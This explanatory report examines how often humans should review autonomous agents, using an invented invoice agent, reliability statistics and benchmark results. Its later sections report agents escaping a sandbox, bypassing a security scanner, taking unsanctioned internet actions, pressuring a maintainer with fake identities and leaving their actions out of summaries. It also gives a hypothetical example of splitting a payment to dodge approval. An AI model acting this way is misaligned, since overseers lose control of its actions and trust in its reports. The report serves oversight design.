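# How often humans should review an autonomous agent that may meet unfamiliar situations

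## What is a human checkpoint, and what makes its frequency hard to set?

A human checkpoint is a point at which a person examines an autonomous agent's plan, action or results and can stop or correct it. An autonomous agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses most of those steps itself. Current agents usually run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that agents have no agreed definition but usually have some capacity to plan, decide and act independently. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from four other countries, adds that designers intend these systems to operate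 without continuous human intervention, which is the trait that matters most for oversight.

When humans don't watch an agent continuously, they have to decide when to check on it. This is hard, mostly because the situations in which a check would help are often ones nobody foresaw.

### Kinds of checkpoint

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses "checkpoint" only for points where the software pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or other input. The wider sense is more useful here because much review happens after the agent has acted.

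Prior approval is review that holds an action until a person allows it. One of IMDA's examples is a payment above a preset amount. Later review is review of work already done, as when an auditor goes through last month's payments. It limits harm only if someone can undo the harm, or if the harm grows with time and finding it early can stop it from growing. An auditor can correct a wrong ledger entry, for example, but can't recover a transfer to a fraudster who has emptied the account. For this reason, the Australian guidance recommends human approval before actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. Its examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records, according to the trade outlet TechInformed.

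Checkpoints also differ in what prompts the review. A fixed checkpoint follows a schedule or sampling rule, regardless of what the agent or a detector reports. A triggered checkpoint happens because the agent, a detector or a rule flags the situation. Either kind can come before or after the action, as these cases from an accounts department show.

| | Prior approval | Later review |
|---|---|---|
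| **Fixed** | The system holds one payment in twenty, drawn at random, until a clerk releases it | Every Friday a clerk opens 20 of the week's payments, drawn at random |
| **Triggered** | A payment above $10,000 waits for a manager | A detector finds two payments of the same amount to one supplier, and a clerk examines both the next morning |

The $10,000 limit counts as a trigger, even though it may look like a fixed rule, because it depends on something visible in the payment, its amount. It misses a $9,000 payment to the wrong company. The random draw can select payments of any size, but most of the payments it sends for review are fine.

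### The invoice agent

This report uses an invented example throughout. A company has an agent that reads each supplier invoice, matches it to an order, records it and pays it. The agent has done 1,000 tasks of 120 types with no serious failure, and 40 of those types came up only once. The other 80 types account for 960 tasks, an average of twelve each, though in a real accounts department a few routine types would probably make up most of those tasks.

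The thousand results are the agent's track record, the observed successes and failures over its past tasks. The company wants to know the failure rate, the probability that a task contains a serious error, but nobody can observe it directly. A clean record is weaker evidence about the failure rate than it looks, because it also depends on the task mix, the proportions of different types of task the agent receives, and on how well people checked the work. An agent is more likely to have a clean record after a year of rent and electricity bills than after a year of disputed construction invoices. The catch rate is the probability that a reviewer who examines a serious error notices and stops it. If it is well below one, a few failures may have been recorded as successes.

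### Three ways to be unfamiliar

The plainest case is a new type of task, such as when a supplier abroad sends the first invoice on which the company must withhold tax. An agent's first attempt at a type of task is called a first encounter. The invoice agent has had 120 first encounters without a serious failure, which counts in its favour. For 40 of those types, however, the company has only that one attempt as evidence.

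An agent can also meet a known task in a changed environment. Suppose it has paid the same cleaning firm sixty times. The sixty-first invoice looks like the others but lists a new bank account, perhaps because a competitor has bought the firm, or perhaps because a criminal sent the invoice. An accounting software update that swaps two date fields would create the same kind of problem. The long record for this type of task all comes from conditions that no longer hold.

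The agent may also gain new powers or face higher stakes, for example if the company raises its payment limit from $5,000 to $250,000 or lets it edit suppliers' bank details. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to act towards a goal. Permission to edit bank details widens the action-space, and dropping a manager's approval increases autonomy. After either change, the agent's existing record comes from a time when it could do less damage.

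It matters who can notice that a situation is unfamiliar. The company knows when it grants the agent a new power and can schedule a review for that day. A simple counter can detect a new type of task if somebody has sorted the tasks sensibly. Under a coarse scheme, the withholding-tax invoice would count as just another foreign invoice, and the 120 types might shrink to 50. A changed environment is probably the hardest to notice, because the document the agent receives can have the same form as the sixty before it.

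### The trade-off

Every review takes a person's time and attention, but errors can go unnoticed between reviews. Some errors do more damage the longer they continue. If the agent stores a wrong tax code and applies it to 20 invoices a day, a weekly review finds up to 100 wrong entries, and a monthly review finds around 400. A clerk can correct all of them, but longer intervals mean more work. Other errors do all their damage at once, so reviewing more often afterward helps only with the next error of that kind.

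The steps within a single long task also depend on one another. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) describe how, if the user checks only at the end, one early mistake can spoil every later step and force a complete restart. They watched eight people supervise three agents on jobs such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked confirming only at the end, but checking every step did not appeal either. One participant said of it, "I'd rather do it myself."

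Reviewing everything an agent does gives up much of the reason for having one. At six minutes a task, reviewing all 1,000 of the invoice agent's tasks takes 100 hours, which may be a large part of the labour the company hoped to save. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency of people to trust an automated system too readily, so reviewers may not read closely even if they are assigned every task. Full review can still be the right policy for a small number of irreversible actions.

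The opposite rule, to review less as trust grows, makes some sense. After the agent has handled a few hundred electricity bills correctly, a clerk hardly needs to check the next one. But the rule causes problems when one level of trust applies to every kind of task. Suppose the company starts by reviewing everything and halves the share it reviews after every 250 tasks without an error. After 1,000 such tasks, it reviews one in sixteen. The first withholding-tax invoice then has the same one-in-sixteen chance of review as an electricity bill, so the company has cut its scrutiny of an unfamiliar task based on evidence from other tasks.

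The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments without setting off any alert. The agent could have had a clean record until then, and checkpoints triggered by alerts would not help. A fixed checkpoint would at least have a person review some of the payments. But the audit logs look legitimate, so a clerk who checked the payments only against the logs would probably pass them, and would have to telephone the supplier to discover the fraud.

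One response is a review floor, a minimum share of the agent's work that people review however good its record is. With a floor of 5%, a clerk would review 50 of every 1,000 tasks indefinitely. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often unfamiliar tasks arrive, how much harm could result from mishandling them, and how many of the agent's mistakes the clerk catches.

### Where the question comes from

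People who supervised industrial processes had to decide how often to check them long before language models existed. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, worked out a procedure for how long a supervisor should wait between readings to maximize payoff, assuming the supervisor resets the controls at each reading. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, then compared people with the optimal strategy. Their subjects predicted a randomly fluctuating signal and were penalized for each sample and for the squared error. They tended to avoid long intervals even where the optimal strategy called for them. So people may check too often as well as too rarely, at least when the statistics of the process are known well enough to calculate an optimum.

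Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied the reverse question of when software should interrupt its user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was below a first threshold, asked the user if it was between the first and a second, and went ahead without asking if it was above the second. Both thresholds come from choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

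The same reasoning works for a payment. Suppose that a question to the clerk costs $2 of time and always gets a correct answer, and that a wrong payment loses $990 compared with no payment. Paying without asking is then better than asking only if

probability of error × $990 < $2,

which means an error probability below about 1 in 500. Raise the possible loss to $99,000 and the limit falls to about 1 in 50,000. The agent and its record are the same in both cases, and higher stakes alone have moved the threshold far beyond anything that 1,000 tasks could establish. The method also needs a trustworthy estimate of the error probability for the task at hand, and an unfamiliar task is one for which that estimate is doubtful.

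A companion paper, *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, posted 2013 but dating from 1999), estimated the loss from delay by multiplying the expected wait before a user reads a message by the rate at which waiting causes loss. An alert is worth sending when it avoids more loss than the interruption causes. The wait depends on the inspection interval, which is the time between the user's unprompted checks of the inbox. For agents, this means fixed and triggered checkpoints partly replace each other. A clerk who checks once a month needs an alarm much more than one who checks every hour.

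*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a system from about 2000 in which each researcher at an institute had a software agent that rescheduled meetings and volunteered its user for presentations. The agents learned from their users' answers when to decide alone and when to ask. Early tests were promising, but once the system ran around the clock, one agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples. Another asked its user, got no answer within five minutes and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, correctly applying a rule it had learned. As the cancelled weekly meeting shows, requiring prior approval does not really hold an action if silence counts as consent. The repeated delays suggest that a reviewer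 sometimes needs to see the whole sequence, since each delay looked reasonable by itself.

Roboticists measured the gap directly. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, defined neglect time as the expected time that a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold, and interaction time as the expected time needed to bring it back to its peak. One person can manage at most

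1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

identical, independent robots. If a robot tolerates 30 minutes of neglect and then needs 10 minutes of attention, the limit is four. Constant review corresponds to a neglect time of zero and a limit of one, a full-time supervisor for each machine. Crandall and colleagues also pointed out that neglect time depends on the surroundings. A robot that can safely run alone in an open space needs attention sooner in a cluttered one with many branching paths. A neglect time measured under the old conditions can therefore be too long for a changed environment, even though the robot and its job are the same.

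Agents now work through far longer chains of action, including a 25-hour coding run that Luo and Leon-Garcia cite. Zhou and colleagues argue that Horvitz's approach, built for single decisions, does not extend to tasks whose steps depend on one another, and they built a model that places checkpoints throughout a task. In a test with 48 participants, 39 preferred its intermediate checkpoints to a single confirmation at the end, and average completion time fell by 13.54%. This is good evidence that checking only at the end can waste time. However, the model measures the harm from an error as the time a user spends finding it, correcting it and redoing the work, and a payment that has already reached the wrong account may be impossible to reverse.

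## How much does a record without failures prove?

A thousand tasks without a serious failure rule out a high failure rate, but not a lower one that would still worry the company. Simple arithmetic gives the highest rate consistent with the record, assuming future tasks resemble past ones. That assumption is less reliable when the agent first meets an unfamiliar situation, so those cases need a separate calculation.

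### The rule of three

If the failure rate is p and tasks are independent, meaning that the result of one task doesn't change the chance of failure on another, the agent completes n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, the probability of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure is about 1 in 23,000, so the company can dismiss that rate. At 0.1%, the probability is 37%, so a run without failures wouldn't be surprising.

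Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate for which a clean record has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which is a good approximation once n passes about 30. For the invoice agent, it gives an upper bound of 0.3%, or one serious failure in about 333 tasks. The bound has 95% confidence: if the true rate were above 0.3%, a record without serious failures would occur less than one time in twenty. This doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%. That probability would also depend on what the company had reason to believe about the rate before the first task.

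An agent with a failure rate of 0.3% has a 95% chance of at least one serious failure in its next 1,000 tasks, since 1 − 0.997^1,000 is about 0.95. The two 95% figures match because the bound is the failure rate at which an agent has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a serious failure, and that chance is the same for the next 1,000 tasks as for the first. The company has no evidence that its agent fails this often, but it can't yet rule that out.

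The same rule gives the number of tasks an agent must complete without a failure before we can rely on its record for a decision. In the earlier payment example, paying without asking made sense if the probability of error was below 1 in 500. Establishing that takes about 1,500 tasks without a failure. For the larger possible loss, the limit was 1 in 50,000, which takes about 150,000 such tasks to establish.

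For 99% confidence, the constant is 4.6 instead of 3. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a safety system that handles 4,602 demands without failure, which supports 99% confidence that its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. The paper also describes the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the plant as a whole, partly because a simpler hardware system stood behind the software. Later testing supported that figure with high confidence. Similarly, if an accounts department's bank refuses any payment above a set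 amount, the department can accept weaker evidence of the agent's reliability.

### What prior beliefs change

Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before any evidence. Under a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and the expected failure rate after n tasks without a failure is 1/(n + 2). For the invoice agent that is about 0.1%, a third of the rule-of-three bound, because it is an average over the possible rates and not an upper limit.

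The formula in effect adds one invented success and one invented failure to the record. After 1,000 clean tasks, the invented failure is the only one, so the estimate depends heavily on it. The Jeffreys prior, also common, in effect adds half a success and half a failure, which halves the estimate to 0.05%. If the agent had failed 50 times in 1,000 tasks, the formula would give 5.09% and the Jeffreys prior 5.04%. The choice of prior can therefore double or halve the estimate for rare failures, though it hardly matters for common ones.

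Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what this means for software that must almost never fail. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer brings no prior knowledge, the chance that it survives a further time t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

Judging from that record alone, a system that has run without failure for some time therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent has about an even chance of completing another 1,000 tasks without a serious failure. Some aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure from testing alone, engineers would have to test for a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years. A strong prior belief that the system is reliable can reduce the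 testing needed, but then the confidence comes almost entirely from the prior. Someone who tests for only a thousand hours and wants even odds of a million essentially has to believe the system will last that long before the test starts.

Fixing errors as they appear does not solve this problem either. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They explain that faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. The errors left in an agent with a long clean record probably also appear only in unusual circumstances.

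Looking back on this work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message but denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone can establish. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors use prior knowledge while stating only the beliefs they can defend. Many priors will fit those beliefs, and the calculation uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. In the simplest case, an expert is 99% confident that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 100,000 and won't commit to anything more. The least favourable prior puts the other 1% of belief on a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then just over 1%, about a thousand times the figure in the original claim. Bishop and colleagues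 call this conservatism "very unforgiving" until extensive failure-free operation supplements the belief.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, added such a record. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below a strict target ε, and wants to claim that it is at or below a looser bound p. After n clean tasks, the least favourable prior puts θ of the belief exactly at ε and the rest at p, or a hair above it, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. The confidence in the claim is then

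θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

For the invoice agent, take a target of 1 in 10,000 and a claim of 1 in 1,000.

| Confidence before the first task that the agent meets the target | Confidence in the claim after 1,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 71% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 96% | 830 |

The rule of three requires about 3,000 clean tasks for the same claim, so the conservative method can require either more tasks than the rule or fewer. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To claim with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Their method requires 69 million if the assessor is initially 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million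 if the assessor is initially 10% confident. A clean record of any length cannot support a claim stricter than the target.

The result then depends on whether the company can justify its 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. A payment program that rejects any bank account missing from an approved list is simple enough to verify this way, but the agent's judgement about a tax rule it has never applied is not. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose that the operator of a new type of system extend its use gradually as evidence of safe operation builds up.

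### How likely is a new type of task?

The calculations so far treat the next task as coming from the same mix as the earlier ones, but they don't measure how often it will be a type the agent has never seen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to estimate this while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park. The chance that the next item is of an unseen type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of items seen so far. For the invoice agent, that is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%.

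We can see why by removing each task from the record in turn and checking whether the other 999 include its type. For exactly 40 of the 1,000 tasks, they don't. If the order of the tasks carries no information, the next task is in almost the same position as each removed task, so its chance of being a new type is about 40 in 1,000.

Of the 1,000 tasks in the record, 120 (12%) were the first of their type. That rate is too high to use as a forecast, because nearly every task was new at the beginning. At a rate of 4%, the next 1,000 tasks would include about 40 first encounters, and probably fewer, since a type is no longer new after the agent first meets it.

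The estimate depends on a stable task mix. If the company buys a subsidiary in Brazil, dozens of new task types may arrive in one month, and no one could have predicted them from the old record. The estimate also leaves out novelty that the list of types doesn't capture, such as a familiar invoice with a new bank account.

### Counting first encounters separately

The company should judge how the agent handles new types of task by the 120 occasions on which it met one. None led to a serious failure, so the rule of three puts an upper bound of 2.5% on the rate of serious failure for new types. The other 880 tasks were of types the agent had done before. Their bound is 0.34%, and they account for most of the evidence behind the headline figure of 0.3%.

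Other fields normally split records this way. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, recommends applying the rule of three to subgroups as well, such as patients of a particular age or sex. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in self-driving cars, models a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

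The split matters most when the task mix changes. Suppose that the company expands abroad and first encounters rise to 40% of the work. Weighting the two bounds by the new shares gives

0.40 × 2.5% + 0.60 × 0.34% ≈ 1.2% per task.

This is four times the headline figure for the same agent. It allows for 12 serious failures in 1,000 tasks instead of 3, which affects how often people should check the agent's work.

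The 1.2% combines two separate 95% bounds, which means taking the worst case for both groups at once. A single 95% bound on the overall rate covers both groups together and allows only pairs of failure rates that would give a clean record at least a 5% chance. This bound is about 1.0%, compared with 0.3% at the old mix. Both calculations give an upper limit, not a prediction. The agent may be just as good at new types as at old ones, but 120 trials can't establish that. Finding out whether agents usually are would take evidence from deployed systems.

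The 2.5% also holds only if future new types resemble the earlier ones, and they may not. The 120 include the agent's first electricity bill and first rent invoice, and common types like these tend to arrive early. The types still missing after 1,000 tasks are more likely to be rare and odd. If only the 40 types that came up once are a fair guide to them, the bound rises to 7.2%. For any one of those 40 types, a single success gives a bound of 95%, which is almost no information. Even twelve successes on one type leave a bound of 22%.

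The result also depends on how the company defines types. A coarse scheme with 50 types gives 50 first encounters and a bound of 5.8%. A scheme that treats every supplier as a type might give 400 first encounters and a bound of 0.75%, but many of those would differ from earlier tasks only in the supplier's name, such as an electricity bill from a second power company. The estimated chance of a new type also changes, because a finer scheme usually leaves more types with only one example. A sensible scheme separates tasks where the correct handling could differ, for example because of tax rules, currency or contract terms. The company should choose its scheme before it looks at the results, because otherwise it could try different schemes until one gave the bound it wanted.

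### Repeated tasks and changed agents

Even the 880 repeats may provide less evidence than 880 independent tasks would, because tasks are often not independent. Bishop and colleagues note that a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur. Conventional software that has succeeded in certain circumstances will likewise succeed when they recur, so sixty successes on identical invoices provide close to the same evidence as one. Agents built on language models vary from run to run, so repeating an invoice is more informative for them, though still less informative than testing sixty different invoices. In an extreme case, suppose tasks come in batches of 20 and the agent gets each batch either all right or all wrong. The 1,000 tasks then amount to 50 independent trials, and the bound is 5.8%.

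*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this problem by letting the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) still assume independence in their main model of a car's safety monitor, but they call the assumption approximate at best.

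A model update also casts doubt on the old record, because it describes the agent as it was before the change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can raise a program's failure rate without limit. Even after a long run of improvements, the latest change may have made the program worse. The company may not choose when an update happens if an outside provider replaces the underlying model.

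Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old record still counts after such a change. In their example, a self-driving car receives new software after driving 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the claim about human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles still count and the car needs no more testing. With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version needed from the start. The new version can need more miles because the assessor had a strong, direct belief that the old version met the safety target, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

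The same formula applies to the invoice agent. In the most favourable row of the table, 1,000 clean tasks made the company 96% confident that the agent's failure rate was at most 1 in 1,000. If the model then changes and the company is 80% confident that the new one is no worse, its confidence in that failure rate drops to 73%. Getting back to 95% takes about 2,200 more clean tasks. New payment software raises the same problem, because the agent and its tools produced the record together.

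### Failures that never entered the record

A clean record also depends on how carefully people looked for failures. When a medical trial reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection was. In the accounts example, under the policy of reviewing everything at first and halving the share after every 250 tasks without an error, clerks would open about 469 of 1,000 tasks. If errors in the other 531 never came to light, the company has only 469 results, and its bound is 0.64%. If the clerks also notice only 80% of the serious errors in the tasks they open, the bound is 0.8%.

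Simulation can quickly make a record much longer without solving this problem. Littlewood and Strigini observed in a 2011 article that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible. Confidence then depends more on the test oracle, which decides whether each result is correct. The company could run a million simulated invoices overnight, but a checking program with the wrong tax rule would pass every invoice on which the agent made the same mistake.

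Prior approval can hide failures in another way. If a clerk corrects a payment before it goes out and nobody logs the correction, the record counts the task as a success. The record then measures the agent and the clerk together. Suppose clerks examined all 1,000 payments and caught 80% of the serious errors. The 0.3% bound applies only to the fifth of errors they missed, so the bound on the agent's own failure rate is 1.5%. If they caught 95%, it is 6%. The better the reviewers were, the less the company can infer about how the agent would do without them. This matters because the company is most likely to consult the record when it is thinking of removing them.

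Logging each correction as a failure helps, but the number of corrections can be misleading. Test drivers of self-driving cars take over when they see a danger, and companies report how often this happens. Zhao and colleagues argue that the takeover rate is not a measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, and they miss dangers that happen to pass without harm. As the software improves, they may also trust it more and pay less attention, which can explain part of a fall in takeovers.

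A log also can't show what would have happened without the review. Salako and Muhammad note that if a car's safety monitor brakes and nothing goes wrong, the safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to model what would have happened otherwise, and the model may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad also find that logs which record a failure without its type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A log entry that reads only "corrected by clerk" has this defect, because the clerk could have fixed a misspelled reference line or stopped a payment to a fraudster.

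## Do agents with strong records behave well in unfamiliar situations?

The invoice agent's 120 first encounters are too few to show whether it handles new tasks as well as old ones. Tests and incidents involving other agents can provide some of the missing evidence about competence (whether an agent can do the task) and, separately, about staying within scope (whether it uses only the means and permissions people have given it).

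Suppose a supplier sends a new kind of invoice for $14,000 while the manager who approves payments above $10,000 is away. An agent that calculates the wrong tax lacks competence, while one that calculates the tax correctly but splits the payment into two $7,000 instalments to avoid needing approval has gone beyond its scope. An auditor who checked only the total and the recipient would miss the second problem.

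Agents have become much better at unfamiliar tasks in 2026. The evidence on whether they stay within the limits set for them is more mixed, and more capable models have not always been better at it.

### Solving unfamiliar tasks

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of 135 small computer games, also called ARC-AGI-3, that are designed to be new to whoever plays them. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting. The designers also tried to keep the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

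Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level that an AI completes, the score is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

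where the human figure comes from a typical person among those who completed the level. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the easy first one contributes only a fifteenth of the total. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI developer Anthropic, with 0.50% after rescoring. A model could earn that by matching people on the first level of one game in thirteen and solving nothing else.

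Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that a current model can work out unfamiliar rules, at least in games.

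### What the surrounding software changes

The two Astra scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes each screen to the model and sends back its moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse more of its earlier work.

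The headline scores also used different amounts of reasoning effort. At the same "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The higher score shows how well Astra can do with memory features OpenAI designed for it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, went from 7.8% to 38.3% on the benchmark when OpenAI ran it with similar features. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings available to all customers but objected to harnesses built specifically to solve the benchmark.

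In its own experiment, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another, so the high score on the first game did not indicate that it would fail on the second.

In these comparisons, the model stayed the same while the software around it changed, so they are relevant to an agent in a changed environment. If a company changes how its invoice agent stores notes or earlier reasoning, the agent may handle new invoices differently even if the provider has not updated the model.

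Processing invoices also differs from playing these games. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. A player can also learn by trying moves, which takes a few extra actions, but the invoice agent can't find out whether a new bank account is genuine by sending money to it.

High scores may also reflect some familiarity with this kind of puzzle. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder notes that the company may have trained for similar puzzles, though this doesn't show that it used the actual games. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and scored below it when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. For the invoice agent, a first withholding-tax invoice may resemble a new game in a known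 style. An invoice involved in a lawsuit could differ more from anything the agent has handled.

### Going beyond the task

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model used inside the company that went beyond what it was told to do. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. In one test, it found a faster way to train a small language model. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. Instead, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier.

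In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted, and worked around a security scanner that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed these kinds of failure. The company paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

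The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw agents act against real people and organisations in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve it.

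AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. However, the actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and the alert eventually came from general security monitoring. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. If an agent leaves an unauthorised action out of its summary, a clerk who relies on that summary may miss the action, so the clerk also needs records that the agent does not write.

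### Does greater competence improve behaviour?

Persistence can help an agent finish a difficult task, but it can also lead the agent to exceed its limits. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better at completing complex tasks but sometimes continued without asking permission. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying within scope with pushing through obstacles.

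Models can still improve both at handling unfamiliar tasks and at staying within their authorised scope. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model exceeds its scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra, which also did much better than Sol on ARC-AGI-3. This is encouraging, though OpenAI ran the test itself, and a test based on one incident may miss other kinds of overreach.

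The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Across the three models, ability kept rising, but how well they stayed within scope first improved and then worsened. When a provider replaces an agent's model with a more capable one, the new model may therefore be worse at staying within its limits.

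### Why these cases give no deployment failure rate

These cases don't show how often deployed agents exceed their scope, because none includes both the number of ordinary tasks the agents did and the number of times they overstepped.

| Case | Safeguards missing or switched off | Why it gives no deployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running model at OpenAI | The model had a sandbox and a scanner, but no monitor that assessed its work as a whole | OpenAI published examples of failures, but no total number of tasks |
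| Hacking tests at AISI | AISI switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, allowed internet access and had no monitor designed to watch the runs live | The agents faced hard hacking challenges under conditions that ordinary customers do not get |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Press accounts do not specify the safeguards | The failures came from internal tests, and OpenAI shelved the model before its public release |

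Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs (8.2%), but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These figures are hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

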